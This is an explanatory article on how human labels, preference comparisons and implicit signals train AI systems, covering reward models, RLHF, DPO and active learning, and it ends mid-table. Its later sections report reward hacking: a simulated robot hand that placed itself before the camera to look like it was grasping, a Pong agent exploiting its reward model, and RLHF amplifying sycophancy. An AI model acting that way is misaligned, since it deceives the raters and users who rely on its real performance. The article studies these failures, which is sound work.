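# How Human Judgements Shape AI Systems: Active Learning, Preference Feedback and Collaborative Filtering, and How Each Fails

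## How human judgements enter a learned system

Many computer programs take part of their behaviour from human judgements, not from rules that an engineer writes out. Spam filters learn from the messages people mark as junk, film sites from the stars people give, chatbots from people's choices between two answers. Developers turn to judgements when they can recognise good behaviour but can't specify it. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward, normally needs someone to write the rule that pays the reward out, and faults in that rule matter. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, cite programs that left a game early to avoid penalties, and others that gathered intermediate rewards without reaching the goal. Learning the reward from people's answers avoids having to write the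 rule. It also means that the program learns from whatever the answers contain, including the raters' haste and their liking for agreement. (A rater, here, is anyone whose judgement goes into training: an expert, a paid labeller, a voter or an ordinary user.)

### Three channels

In active learning, the system chooses which examples people judge. For example, a photo app that sorts pictures by face may show its owner two photographs it can't match and ask whether they show the same person. Choosing examples that teach the system most reduces the labelling people have to do, which can be slow. Settles (2009) reports in *Active Learning Literature Survey* that marking up one minute of speech sound by sound can take nearly seven hours. He illustrates the gain with 400 artificial points in two clusters. A simple classifier sorted 70% of the remaining points correctly after learning from 30 randomly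 picked labels, and 90% when the 30 labels were picked close to its dividing line, where it was least certain. The gain was smaller on real text. After 30 labels, a classifier separating baseball posts from hockey posts was 81% accurate with chosen examples and 73% accurate with random ones.

Preference feedback consists of human judgements of a system's outputs, usually a choice between two of them. A common example is a chatbot that shows its user two answers to the same question and asks them to pick one. Raters don't need to be able to write a good answer themselves, so the method is useful for qualities such as tone or politeness. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that it is hard to write down a single correct response for such qualities.

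Collaborative filtering predicts one person's ratings from patterns in many people's ratings. A film site recommends a thriller to a customer because other customers with similar past ratings liked it, and the site doesn't need a description of the film. Hu, Koren and Volinsky, in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, trace the term to the developers of Tapestry, which they call the first recommender system. They also describe the method's "cold start" problem, which is that it cannot predict ratings for a film that nobody has rated yet.

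Developers can mix the channels. A laboratory that trains a chatbot on comparisons, for instance, can use active learning to pick the comparisons.

### Five steps from question to behaviour

In every channel the developers settle five things: whom they ask, what they ask about, how people answer, how to combine the answers, and how strongly to optimise the system against the result. Meta's chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, which Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe, make a convenient illustration:

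1. Whom they ask. Meta relied mainly on trained annotators and also used the reactions of ordinary users.
2. What they ask about. Annotators saw internal test chats and real conversations. Meta sampled the real ones so that no single character supplied more than 3% of them and at least 10% were opening turns.
3. How people answer. Annotators ranked two alternative replies by how engaging they were. Users gave a thumbs-up or a heart, or simply kept talking.
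4. How to combine the answers. The annotators' rankings trained one model that scores replies, and smaller models predicted the users' reactions.
5. How strongly to optimise. Meta trained 15 successive versions towards higher scores, and tried to keep each step small enough not to overfit the scoring model.

Seven of the eight versions that Meta deployed after the public launch raised engagement in week-long tests on live users, by up to 19.4% on the measure of depth. The method therefore improved what Meta had mainly asked its annotators to judge. They also checked for other things, such as needless refusals, but for the comparison behind the main reward they chose the more engaging reply, which is not necessarily truer or wiser.

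The second step can fail if the question has no right answer. Settles describes a 1992 experiment in which Baum and Lang had a program generate images of handwritten characters for people to label. Many of the images were hybrids of several characters, so no label fitted them.

### What each kind of answer leaves out

A label puts an item in a category, such as spam or not spam, permitted or forbidden, but doesn't record how clearly the item belongs there or how sure the rater was. An advertisement that barely breaks a rule gets the same label as one that clearly breaks it.

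Ratings restore some information about how strongly a person likes an item, but each person reads the scale differently, so one customer's four stars may be another's three. Kaufmann and colleagues attribute this to a lack of grounding. A rater who judges one item alone has no fixed reference point and so finds it hard to stay consistent. The numbers also do not behave like quantities, since a five does not necessarily express five times the approval of a one.

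Comparisons supply the missing reference point, because each answer is judged against the other. Kaufmann and colleagues find them generally easier to give than ratings, and less prone to bias and inconsistency, but each one carries little information. It records which answer won, but not by how much or whether the winner was any good. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, illustrate the problem with two chatbots and three questions. Chatbot A is better on one question by 100 units of value, because it avoids a dangerous medical error. Chatbot B is better on the other two by 0.2 units each, because of spelling and style, so it wins two to one. They also prove that no training method that uses only such win-or-lose data can always pick the most preferred model. The proof doesn't show how common failures are, but trade-offs between questions do happen in practice. In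 one training run that they followed across 100 test examples, the overall error fell while 27% of the examples got worse.

Implicit signals are traces of behaviour, such as clicks, purchases and viewing time. They are plentiful and require no effort from the user. Hu and colleagues, who built a television recommender, describe the limitations of these signals. They include no clear negative feedback, since a viewer who skipped a programme may have disliked it or never heard of it. They are also very noisy, because the set may be on while the viewer sleeps, and a purchase may be a gift. A larger value indicates more confidence that the user likes something, not how much they like it, since someone may watch a favourite film once and a fairly good series every week.

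The buttons under a chatbot's answer fall somewhere in between. A heart or a thumbs-up is a deliberate judgement, but only some users give one, and only when they choose to. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) uses the heart because it is unambiguous, common enough, and correlated with longer-term measures such as whether users come back. A missing reaction still has to be interpreted, and the models of Nie and colleagues count a reply without a thumbs-up as a zero, whether the user disliked it or just didn't bother to rate it. They found the users' signals noisy even after heavy filtering, so they kept the annotators' rankings as the primary reward.

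### Turning comparisons into a score

To train a system on thousands of separate choices, developers first need to combine them into one measure. Voting rules offer one way (the Borda count, for example, scores an option by how often it beats the others, summed over all voters). Collaborative filtering keeps people apart, often through matrix factorisation, which explains a table of ratings by a few hidden numbers for each person and each item. Preference feedback usually rests on the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference:

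P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The chance is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% with a gap of 1, 88% with a gap of 2, and 95% with a gap of 3. The right-hand side is the logistic function, written σ, so the formula shortens to σ(r(A) − r(B)).

Since nobody observes the scores, developers estimate them by maximum likelihood, which means finding the scores that make people's actual answers most probable. Suppose raters compare A with B a hundred times and choose A 73 times. For any candidate gap between the two scores, the logarithm of the probability of that record is 73 × log σ(gap) + 27 × log σ(−gap). A gap of 0 gives −69.3, a gap of 1 gives −58.3, and a gap of 2 gives −66.7. The highest value occurs at a gap of log(73/27), or about 0.99.

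Real data are much thinner. As Whitfill and Slocum point out, a preference dataset typically holds a single comparison for each pair of answers, and one win taken alone would push the estimated gap towards infinity. Developers therefore don't estimate a separate score for each answer. They train a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a number, so that evidence about one pair carries over to similar ones. The usual recipe takes a language model and replaces its last layer with one that produces a single score. For each comparison, training then reduces the quantity

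loss = −log σ(r(preferred answer) − r(rejected answer))

If the preferred answer is already ahead by 2, the loss is 0.13 and the network's weights change little, but if it is behind by 2, the loss is 2.13 and they change much more. Liu and colleagues observe that when the score is a weighted sum of features of the text, this is ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features. Any feature that tends to distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones gets a weight, whether or not the raters cared about it. For this reason, Meta screened its pairs by how much the two replies differed in length and number of emojis.

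The predicted choice between two answers to a question depends only on the difference between their scores. Adding ten to the score of every answer to that question would not change any prediction, so a score of 7 is meaningful only in comparison with the score of another answer to the same question.

The model also makes two questionable assumptions about people. The first is that all raters share the same scores. A 73% preference for A gives an estimated gap of 1 whether every rater wavers between A and B or 73% firmly want A and 27% firmly want B. The second is that the more consistently people prefer an option, the more strongly they prefer it. Whitfill and Slocum compare fixing an obvious spelling mistake with correcting dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone prefers the better version in both cases, so the formula treats the two improvements as equally large.

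Their remedy is to ask people directly how strong their preference is. For more than 25,000 pairs of answers, five labellers said how much they would pay for the better one, and they reported that this took 6 to 10% longer than simply choosing. A model that learned from these amounts predicted unseen amounts with 56% less error than a model that learned from choices alone. This is partly because the test used the same kind of data the first model was trained on. The amounts were also hypothetical, since the labellers didn't actually pay. The result does answer the old worry that people's statements of how strongly they prefer something are just noise.

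### Optimising against the score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a system to raise its score under a reward model. It doesn't simply maximise the score, because the reward model is reliable only for answers resembling those that raters judged. A system free to wander will find answers that score well through the reward model's mistakes. The objective therefore has two parts. In the form that Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use, training maximises

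expected reward − (1/β) × KL divergence from the base model

The base model is the system before this stage of training. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new system's answer probabilities have moved from the base model's. For each answer the new system produces, the calculation divides its probability under the new system by its probability under the base model. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithms of these ratios. It is zero when the probabilities are unchanged and large when the new system often gives answers that the base model almost never gave.

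β is the optimisation pressure. A small β makes movement expensive and holds the system near its starting behaviour, while a large β makes movement cheap. Notation varies here: Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write β where Shapira and colleagues write 1/β, so in their formulas a large β means a cautious system.

The objective has an exact solution. For each possible answer to a prompt,

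new probability = base probability × exp(β × reward) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Take a question with two possible answers. The base model gives A 10% of the time and B 90%, and the reward model scores A one point higher. With β = 1, A's share rises to 23%. With β = 3 it is 69%, and with β = 5 it is 94%. The raters' verdict is identical throughout. A mild preference on their part becomes near-uniform behaviour because the developers turned up the pressure.

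The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a short proof. Some algebra turns the objective into (1/β) × (log Z − the KL divergence between the new system and the distribution in the formula). Training can't change Z, and a KL divergence is never below zero, so the objective is highest when the system matches the formula exactly.

Nobody can compute Z for a language model in practice, because it sums over every possible answer. Developers instead approach the solution through repeated small updates, commonly with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that limits how much each update can change the model. Rafailov and colleagues solved the formula for the reward and put the result into the Bradley-Terry model, where Z cancels because both answers share a prompt. This gives a loss that trains the language model directly on the comparisons. Their method, direct preference optimisation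 (DPO), needs no separate reward model, but it keeps the Bradley-Terry assumptions about raters.

A reward model can also steer a system without further training. In best-of-N selection, the system drafts N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the top one. N, like β in training, sets how strongly the reward model influences the output. A single draft has a 10% chance of being in the top tenth of the system's answers, as ranked by the reward model. The best of four drafts has a 34% chance, and the best of sixteen has an 81% chance. Developers can also train the system on the top-scoring answers, as Meta did with recent user conversations.

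Greater pressure, through β or N, never lowers the expected score, but it may lower the quality the score stands for. Overoptimisation means raising the learned score past the point where that quality stops improving. Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering the user when the facts or sound judgement call for correction. Shapira and colleagues measure a narrower version of sycophancy, which is how often a system endorses a false belief conveyed in the user's message.

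## Asking experts about borderline advertisements: active learning at Google

Google screens the advertisements it carries for content that breaks its policies, such as clickbait. Fewer than 1% of the ads in its live traffic are clickbait, and recognising them takes some cultural knowledge. The policies also change, and in the worst case engineers must then retrain the screening model on entirely new labels. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) describes experiments in which Google Ads replaced about 100,000 labels from crowd workers with fewer than 500 from policy experts. Agreement between a small language model and the experts rose by up to 65%. However, the experiments changed both who judged the ads and which ads they judged, and the study does not establish how much each change contributed.

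### From a large pool to a few hundred questions

The process starts with a language model that has had no training on the policy. Engineers give it a prompt that defines clickbait and asks whether a given ad qualifies, and it labels a large pool of ads this way. It misses much of the real clickbait. The following steps look for places where its labels conflict:

1. Software sorts the ads labelled clickbait into clusters of similar ads, and does the same separately for the ads labelled benign.
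2. Where a clickbait cluster overlaps a benign one, the software finds pairs of ads that lie closest together but have opposite labels.
3. Experts judge those pairs. If there are too many for the budget, pairs that cover more of the pool go first.
4. Engineers split the experts' labels at random. One part tests the model, and the other fine-tunes it, which means training it further on the new examples.
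5. The cycle repeats with the fine-tuned model until it agrees with the experts as well as they agree with each other, or until it stops improving.

This is a kind of pool-based active learning. The system holds a large stock of unlabelled examples, scores each one for how useful its label would be, sends the highest scorers to people, retrains and starts again. The usual scores measure the model's uncertainty. Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018), in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, call entropy perhaps the most widely used:

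entropy(x) = −Σ P(y | x) log P(y | x)

Here P(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to label y for example x, and the sum runs over all possible labels. The system asks about the example with the highest entropy. Margin sampling looks only at the two leading labels,

margin(x) = P(most likely label | x) − P(second most likely label | x)

and asks about the example with the smallest margin. When there are only two labels, both rules pick the example whose probability is nearest to 50%. With three they can part ways. Suppose an ad may be permitted, restricted or forbidden, and the model gives one ad probabilities of 50%, 49% and 1%, and another 40%, 30% and 30%. The first has an entropy of 0.74 and a margin of 0.01, the second an entropy of 1.09 and a margin of 0.10. Margin sampling asks about the first ad, which is nearly a tie, and entropy sampling asks about the second, where all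 three labels are still plausible.

Google's process relies on the fact that if two neighbouring ads have opposite labels, the model's dividing line must run between them. It doesn't use either formula.

Asking experts about borderline ads can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. Suppose ads are scored from 0 to 1 by how exaggerated their wording is, and the policy forbids everything above some unknown threshold. An expert first judges an ad at 0.5. If it is permitted, the threshold is higher, so the expert next judges an ad at 0.75. Each answer halves the range where the threshold can be, so seven answers narrow it to 1/128 of the scale, less than 1%. Most randomly picked ads fall outside that range, so labelling them doesn't narrow it further. A hundred random ads lie about 1% apart on average, so it takes roughly a hundred random labels to match the precision of seven chosen ones.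 Locating the threshold ten times more precisely takes three or four more chosen labels, or about 900 more random ones.

Real ads don't meet the conditions for such a saving. The halving works only if every answer is right, because one mistake sends the search into the wrong half for good. It also needs an example of each kind to start from. If clickbait filled only a narrow stretch in the middle of the scale, the search couldn't start until somebody found a first case. Fewer than 1% of ads are clickbait, so that would take more than 100 random ads on average. Google's first pass with an untrained language model helps with this second problem by collecting likely clickbait cheaply. In the sets that the experts judged, about 40% of the ads broke the policy.

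### Agreement beyond chance

Krause and Chang don't assume that every ad has a true label, since policy experts disagree among themselves. They measure how well two sets of labels match with Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

The observed agreement, p_o, is the share of items that both raters label the same way. The expected agreement, p_e, is the share they would label the same way if each flagged items at random, at their usual rate.

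If two raters each flag 5% of ads, they would by chance both flag 0.05 × 0.05 of the ads and both pass 0.95 × 0.95, so their expected agreement is 0.905. If they actually agree on 95% of all ads, kappa is (0.95 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.47. Out of 1,000 ads, each rater flags 50, but only 25 of those are the same ads. A rater who never flagged anything would also agree with either of them on 95% of ads, but with a kappa of zero. Values above 0.8 are usually considered exceptionally good, and values above 0.4 acceptable.

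Google tried the process on two tasks, one simpler and one harder, with two versions of its Gemini Nano language model. The comparison models trained on about 100,000 crowd labels per task, around 95% of them benign. For the simpler task, experts supplied roughly 400 labels for fine-tuning and 250 for testing over six rounds. For the harder one they supplied roughly 250 and 150 over five rounds. The kappas were as follows:

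| | Simpler task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with each other | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Crowd workers with experts | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| 1.8-billion-parameter model, crowd labels | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| 1.8-billion-parameter model, expert labels | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 3.25-billion-parameter model, crowd labels | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| 3.25-billion-parameter model, expert labels | 0.56 | 0.38 |

The larger model improved by 55 to 65%, and agreed with the experts nearly as well as the crowd workers did. The smaller model gained essentially nothing from better labels on better-chosen ads. The number of training labels fell 250-fold on one task and 400-fold on the other. The 10,000 in the title refers to larger production models, for which Krause and Chang give no scores.

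No model was trained on expert labels for randomly picked ads, so the two training sets differ in the skill of the raters, the choice of ads and the proportion of violations. Any of these could explain the gain. Krause and Chang emphasize the raters. In their experience, labels need a kappa above 0.8 to beat crowd labels reliably, although the experts on the harder task beat them with 0.78.

### Where experts disagree

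Krause and Chang treat agreement between experts as the upper limit on the model's performance. If two experts label an ad differently, the model has to contradict one of them. When both experts flag 40% of ads, a kappa of 0.78 means they disagree on about 11%. If the training set contains only one expert's label for such an ad, the model learns that expert's interpretation as though it were the policy.

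Strictly speaking, this ceiling applies to a model that imitates one expert. Suppose two experts share a view of the policy, and each departs from it independently on 5% of ads. They agree with each other on 90.5% of ads, but a model that had learned the shared view would agree with each of them on 95%. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern among human raters. Six crowd workers judged whether German TikTok comments were hostile to immigrants, and their average kappa with one another was 0.47. A specialist who judged a sample of the same comments had an average kappa of 0.65 with the individual workers. To learn a shared view, though, developers need several answers per item, so they can afford to label fewer items.

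In Google's experiments the models stopped well short of the ceiling, so disagreement between experts can't explain the whole gap. Disagreement is still a particular problem for active learning, because it asks experts about ads near the model's dividing line. An ad can fall there because its wording is ambiguous or the policy is unclear, and people find such ads hard too. Among the TikTok comments, pairs of raters agreed more than 90% of the time on clear-cut topics and only 56 to 69% of the time on contested ones.

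Google had the same problem with ads that become offensive next to a particular search, such as a "night out" dress shown to someone looking for a dress for an eight-year-old's graduation. *Enhancing User Safety* (Kumar, Xi and colleagues, 2026) reports that raters disagreed about borderline cases, and that the poor labels limited the original classifier. Deeper networks often just became more confident in wrong answers. The team took majority votes, discarded labels from raters who did badly on a test set of unambiguous examples, and had experts review likely mistakes. Such a test can expose careless raters, but it can't show whose judgement to trust on borderline ads.

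Rewording the question may help more. When Hakimi and colleagues first asked for a single verdict on each comment, agreement was very low, at 0.175 on Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters. They then split the question in two, asking whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy and, if so, whether it portrayed these groups negatively. Agreement on the later rounds was 0.43 to 0.49 on Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure. The figures aren't exactly comparable, but some of the apparent difference of opinion probably came from asking people to decide several things at once.

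### What the chosen examples leave out

Examples picked for their difficulty don't represent the pool they came from. This sampling bias can leave a model with errors that further labelling never corrects. Suppose ads fall into four groups, ordered from least to most exaggerated, and the classifier can only set one threshold. The first group holds 45% of ads, all permitted. The second and third hold 5% each. Every ad in the second is forbidden, while in the third the lower half is permitted and the upper half forbidden. The fourth group holds the remaining 45%, all forbidden.

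A few random labels will come almost entirely from the two big groups, so the first threshold lands between them, say inside the third group. The labels requested near that threshold switch cleanly from permitted to forbidden in the middle of the third group, so the threshold settles there. The classifier then passes every ad in the second group, which gives an error rate of 5%. A threshold just below the second group would have an error rate of 2.5%, but the system never requests labels for the ads that would reveal this, no matter how many labels it collects.

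*Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning* (Dasgupta and Hsu, 2008), an early response, used the clusters in the unlabelled data. Google's process also uses clusters and spreads its questions across the pool. But experts see only ads whose near neighbours received the opposite label. If the untrained model labels a whole family of clickbait as benign, that family contains no conflicting pairs, so no expert sees it unless later fine-tuning changes some of its labels.

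*On Statistical Bias in Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) gives a way to correct the bias. Every item must have some known chance of selection, which developers can arrange by picking an item at random now and then. Training then gives less weight to the kinds of example that the selection rule favours. When the labelled set is a small part of the pool, an item that was twice as likely to be chosen as under random selection counts about half as much. The correction improved a straight line fitted to curved data, but slightly worsened a neural network with about 80,000 parameters that classified handwritten digits.

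Farquhar and colleagues attribute this to two opposite biases in the network's measured error. A flexible model fits its training examples too closely, which makes its error look smaller than it is, while a training set full of hard examples makes the error look larger. The two biases partly cancelled, so removing one exposed the other. Language models are flexible too, but Farquhar and colleagues tested only small models, so the same may not hold for models with billions of parameters. Their result also wouldn't help a model with a blind spot where it has no labels at all.

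Sampling bias has a simpler effect on testing. In *Limitations of Assessing Active Learning Performance at Runtime*, Kottke, Schellinger and colleagues (2019) simulated a classifier and tested it on points near its dividing line. The test strongly underestimated its accuracy. Google's test ads came from the same selection process as its training ads, so a kappa of 0.56 describes agreement on hard cases. Most ads in ordinary traffic are easy, but clickbait is so rare that if a model wrongly flagged even 1% of the other ads, false alarms would outnumber the clickbait. The test also favours the model trained on borderline ads over the one trained mostly on benign ones.

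Another worry is that labels usually remain in use after the model that selected them has been replaced. Lowell and colleagues had three kinds of text classifier select training data for one another. When the task was to separate subjective from objective statements, a recurrent network was 82.9% accurate after training on random examples and 84.1% after training on its own selection, but 82.7% after training on either of the other classifiers' selections. On customer reviews, with a larger training set, it was less accurate after training on its own selection (66.3%) than on random examples (68.0%). Selected data transferred better when the task was to find names in text, where it beat random data in seven of eight comparisons between models and tied in the other.

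Those classifiers are now old. More recently, *Active Learning for Scalable Data Selection in Instruction Tuning* found that a much smaller model can guide the choice of training data for a language model, although the goal was to save computation rather than people's time. Google also uses so few labels that little is lost if a new model can't use the old ones, since a few hundred new labels will replace them.

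### Choosing examples now that machines can label

Google's study did not compare chosen examples with random ones using the same raters, but Hakimi and colleagues did so for the TikTok comments. They first trained classifiers on 30 labelled comments, then added 50 more in each of ten rounds. They tried four selection rules on four language models, with ten repetitions, and no rule reliably beat random choice. Entropy came closest. With human labels, it averaged 0.658 over the ten rounds, against 0.647 for random selection, on a score that combines missed cases and false alarms and weights hostile and harmless comments equally.

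However, their pool had already been filtered. A language model had cut 277,902 comments down to the 25,974 that concerned immigration, and the researchers had oversampled likely hostile comments for the human raters. Selection can add less in such a pool, and may matter more where violations are rare. Google's first pass is also a filter, so its gain quite possibly came mostly from expert labels and a better balance of ads, and little from pairing neighbours. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) reports a similar lack of benefit from selecting preference comparisons for DPO, with models of up to 7 billion parameters.

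People who use active learning are more positive. *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP* (Romberg, Schröder and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 144 language-processing practitioners. Of the 33 who described a recent project with human raters, 28 would use the method again, though the researchers had deliberately invited people who publish on it. Users mentioned hard cases most often as an obstacle. Only two of the projects used a model with a billion parameters or more. *LAUD* (2025) reports that, for language models, fine-tuning on actively selected labels consistently beat prompting with instructions or a few examples. That is good evidence for collecting labels, but it doesn't separate the value of the labels from the value of selecting them.

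Cheap machine labels weaken the case further. In the TikTok study, 530 human labels cost $44, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 labelled the entire filtered pool for $28. On one of the four language models, a classifier trained on the machine labels scored 0.771, against 0.703 for one trained on the 530 human labels selected by entropy. On three of the four, classifiers trained on the machine labels also outscored those trained on 3,800 human labels. *Next Generation Active Learning* (2026) replaces the human annotator with a mixture of language models.

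Google has moved in the same direction with offensive search ads. Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned a Gemini model on several thousand borderline examples labelled by humans, then used it to label the training data for a faster classifier. Offensive pairings of search and ad fell by more than 80%, as judged by a separate Gemini model. When that model and human experts disagreed on difficult test cases, a panel of policy experts agreed with the model's label more often than with the human experts'.

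Machine labels have their own faults. In the TikTok study, every language model flagged more comments about border control than the human raters did, by at least 45 percentage points. Classifiers trained on machine labels were also more confident in their mistakes. With GPT-5.2's labels, 11 to 30% of errors had a confidence above 90%, compared with 2 to 14% with human labels. A system that sends people only its uncertain cases would miss these high-confidence errors.

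## The simulated backflip: choosing which comparisons to ask for

Active learning can choose which comparisons to ask people for, as well as which labels. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used it to train simulated robots and programs that play Atari games. The paper's best-known result is a backflip by Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot.

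People easily recognise a backflip but find it hard to define. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) gives a reward formula that took two hours to write. The formula multiplies the speed of backward rotation by a factor that grows with height and a few other quantities. It produces backflips, but OpenAI found them much less elegant than those of a robot trained on about 900 human choices, which took less than an hour to collect.

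### From pairs of clips to a reward

The robot starts by moving at random. Software cuts its movements into 1.5-second clips and shows a rater two at a time. The rater picks the left clip, the right clip, "tie" or "can't tell". A reward model is trained on these choices, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the robot's behaviour to increase the predicted reward. These steps run in parallel, so raters soon see the new behaviour and can correct the reward model's mistakes. For the backflip, the 900 pairs amount to 45 minutes of footage, out of about 70 hours of simulated practice.

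The reward model scores each moment of a clip, and the clip's score is the sum. The Bradley-Terry formula then predicts the choice:

P(left clip preferred) = σ(sum of scores in left clip − sum of scores in right clip)

A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, and comparisons marked "can't tell" are left out of training. Similar moments appear in many clips, so the model can learn which moments raters like even though nobody scores them individually.

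Christiano and colleagues also assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, which changes the predicted chance from P to 0.9 × P + 0.05. Without this change, if a rater hits the wrong key on a pair whose scores differ by 10, the loss is 10, and training would distort the reward model to fit the mistake. With it, the loss from any one answer is at most −log 0.05, or about 3.

### Disagreement and uncertainty

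To choose which pairs of clips to show, Christiano and colleagues trained an ensemble of three reward models. Each learned from its own random sample of the answers so far, in which some answers appeared more than once and others not at all. The researchers drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, had every model predict the rater's choice, and kept the pairs on which the predictions varied most.

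Uncertainty sampling, which was introduced for labels in Google's advertising case, would choose pairs only by how close the overall prediction is to 50%. It would therefore favour a pair for which all three models give a 0.5 chance that the rater will prefer the left clip. One more answer won't settle such a near-tie, and it won't support one model over another, since all three gave that answer the same probability.

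Now suppose the models predict 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The average is still 0.5, so uncertainty sampling treats this pair like the near-tie. But if the rater picks the left clip, the model that predicted 0.9 becomes more credible. If all three started with equal weight, Bayes' rule changes their weights to 7%, 33% and 60%, and their combined prediction rises from 0.5 to 0.71.

Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, measure how much an answer is expected to teach by its information gain:

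information gain = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the separate predictions

The information gain is 1 − 1 = 0 bits for the near-tie and 1 − 0.65 = 0.35 bits for the pair that divides the models. The variance that Christiano and colleagues used also separates these two cases, but the two measures can rank pairs differently. Predictions of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 have a higher variance than predictions of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.3, but a lower information gain (0.08 bits against 0.14). The second set has the higher gain because two of its models give one answer a probability of only 0.01, and if the rater gives that answer, it nearly rules both of them out.

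Zhou and Biyik compared information gain, disagreement and entropy on 12 simulated control tasks, with 60 questions per task and five ways of representing a reward model's uncertainty. Only information gain matched or beat random questions with all five. A program generated the answers from the tasks' true rewards, with some noise.

### What the answers achieved

Christiano and colleagues first tried tasks that already had a reward, which they hid from the system and used only to measure success. Contractors answered 700 questions for most of the eight robotics tasks and 5,500 for each of seven Atari games, taking 3 to 5 seconds per question. The robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. Results on the games were mixed. In Qbert, the player trained on human answers never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. In Enduro, a racing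 game, the player trained on human answers beat the usual algorithm, which had trouble discovering by trial and error how to pass another car. Raters had rewarded progress towards passing a car as well as passing itself. Each result with human answers comes from a single run, though, so luck may account for some of the differences.

The contractors had to follow instructions rather than their own taste. For a four-legged robot called Ant, for example, the instructions were to prefer a robot standing upright and to break ties by its speed to the right. So these tasks tested whether choices could convey a known rule. The backflip is closer to the method's real purpose, and so are two other new behaviours. A robot learned to move forward on one leg after 800 choices, and a car in Enduro learned to keep level with other cars after about 1,300. The researchers made the choices for all three behaviours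 themselves, and their evidence of success is a set of videos.

Christiano and colleagues then removed parts of the method one at a time to find out which mattered, using a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. The results only weakly support choosing questions by disagreement, which did worse than random choice on some tasks. They call their measure of uncertainty crude. Three models may be too few to measure it well, and the clips that divide them may be odd ones that provide little information about ordinary behaviour.

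The form of the questions made a clearer difference. On the robotics tasks, learning from comparisons worked much better than learning from numerical scores, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. On the games, neither was consistently better. The robots' reward model learned much less per question from single frames than from clips. With longer clips it learned more per question but less per frame, so the researchers looked for the shortest clip that a rater could judge without spending extra time working out the situation.

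The reward model itself saved the most human effort, because it can score millions of moments after people have judged a few thousand clips. Christiano and colleagues estimate that it cut the human feedback needed by a factor of roughly 1,000. For an Atari game, 5,000 answers took about five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage, and the computing cost about $25. At those prices, choosing questions more cleverly could save little more. It is more worthwhile when each answer requires an expert.

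### When the questions stop

In another test, the researchers collected all the answers at the start of training. In Pong, the agent then sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and kept the same rally going for ever. Leike, Martic and Legg explain in *Learning through human feedback* (2017) that the agent keeps exploring after the feedback ends, so the reward model has to score situations that no rater has judged. If it scores some of them too highly, training steers the agent towards them.

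This is overoptimisation. A KL penalty limits it in language models, but would hold a robot near the random movements it starts with, so Christiano and colleagues relied on new answers instead. For the robotics tasks they collected a quarter of the comparisons before training and the rest during it, at a gradually falling rate. For the games, the reward model learned only from the latest 3,000 answers, which stopped old behaviour from dominating the data.

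### The hand in front of the camera

Fresh answers don't help if the raters can't see what matters. OpenAI describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene, which helped raters judge depth.

The raters may have answered sensibly, because a hand closed around the object and a hand hovering in front of it can look the same from the camera's position. The reward model then learns to reward the look of a grasp. The robot need not intend to deceive anyone, because training reinforces whatever scores well. Choosing comparisons on which the reward models disagree wouldn't reveal the problem, because all three learn from the same mistaken answers and can agree while being wrong. The white lines worked because they changed what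 the raters could see. Fluent text can mislead the raters of language models much as the camera angle misled these raters.

Christiano and colleagues had already encountered a milder form of the problem. The standard rewards for their robotics tasks include a penalty for large forces at the joints. Raters can't see these forces in a video, so the researchers removed the penalty. This made the comparison with ordinary training fair, but it meant the method was never tested on a goal that the video doesn't show.

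### Choosing comparisons for language models

Recent studies apply the same idea to chatbots' answers, but most of them take the judgements from a language model or an existing dataset instead of putting the chosen comparisons to people.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model as the judge. For each prompt, 30 language models each write an answer. An ensemble estimates every answer's score and the uncertainty of that estimate, and a selection rule picks two answers. The judge then rates both from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and how well they follow the instructions, and the answer with the higher average wins. The ensemble learns from the result before the next batch.

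Melikidze and colleagues used each rule to build a dataset from the same 60,000 or so prompts. On each dataset, they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and separately trained a reward model. The table gives the gain over the untrained starting point, averaged over four benchmarks for the fine-tuned model and measured on one benchmark for the reward model. They treat differences below 0.008 for the fine-tuned model and 0.02 for the reward model as noise.

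| Pair that the rule picks | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random pair | +0.046 | +0.278 |
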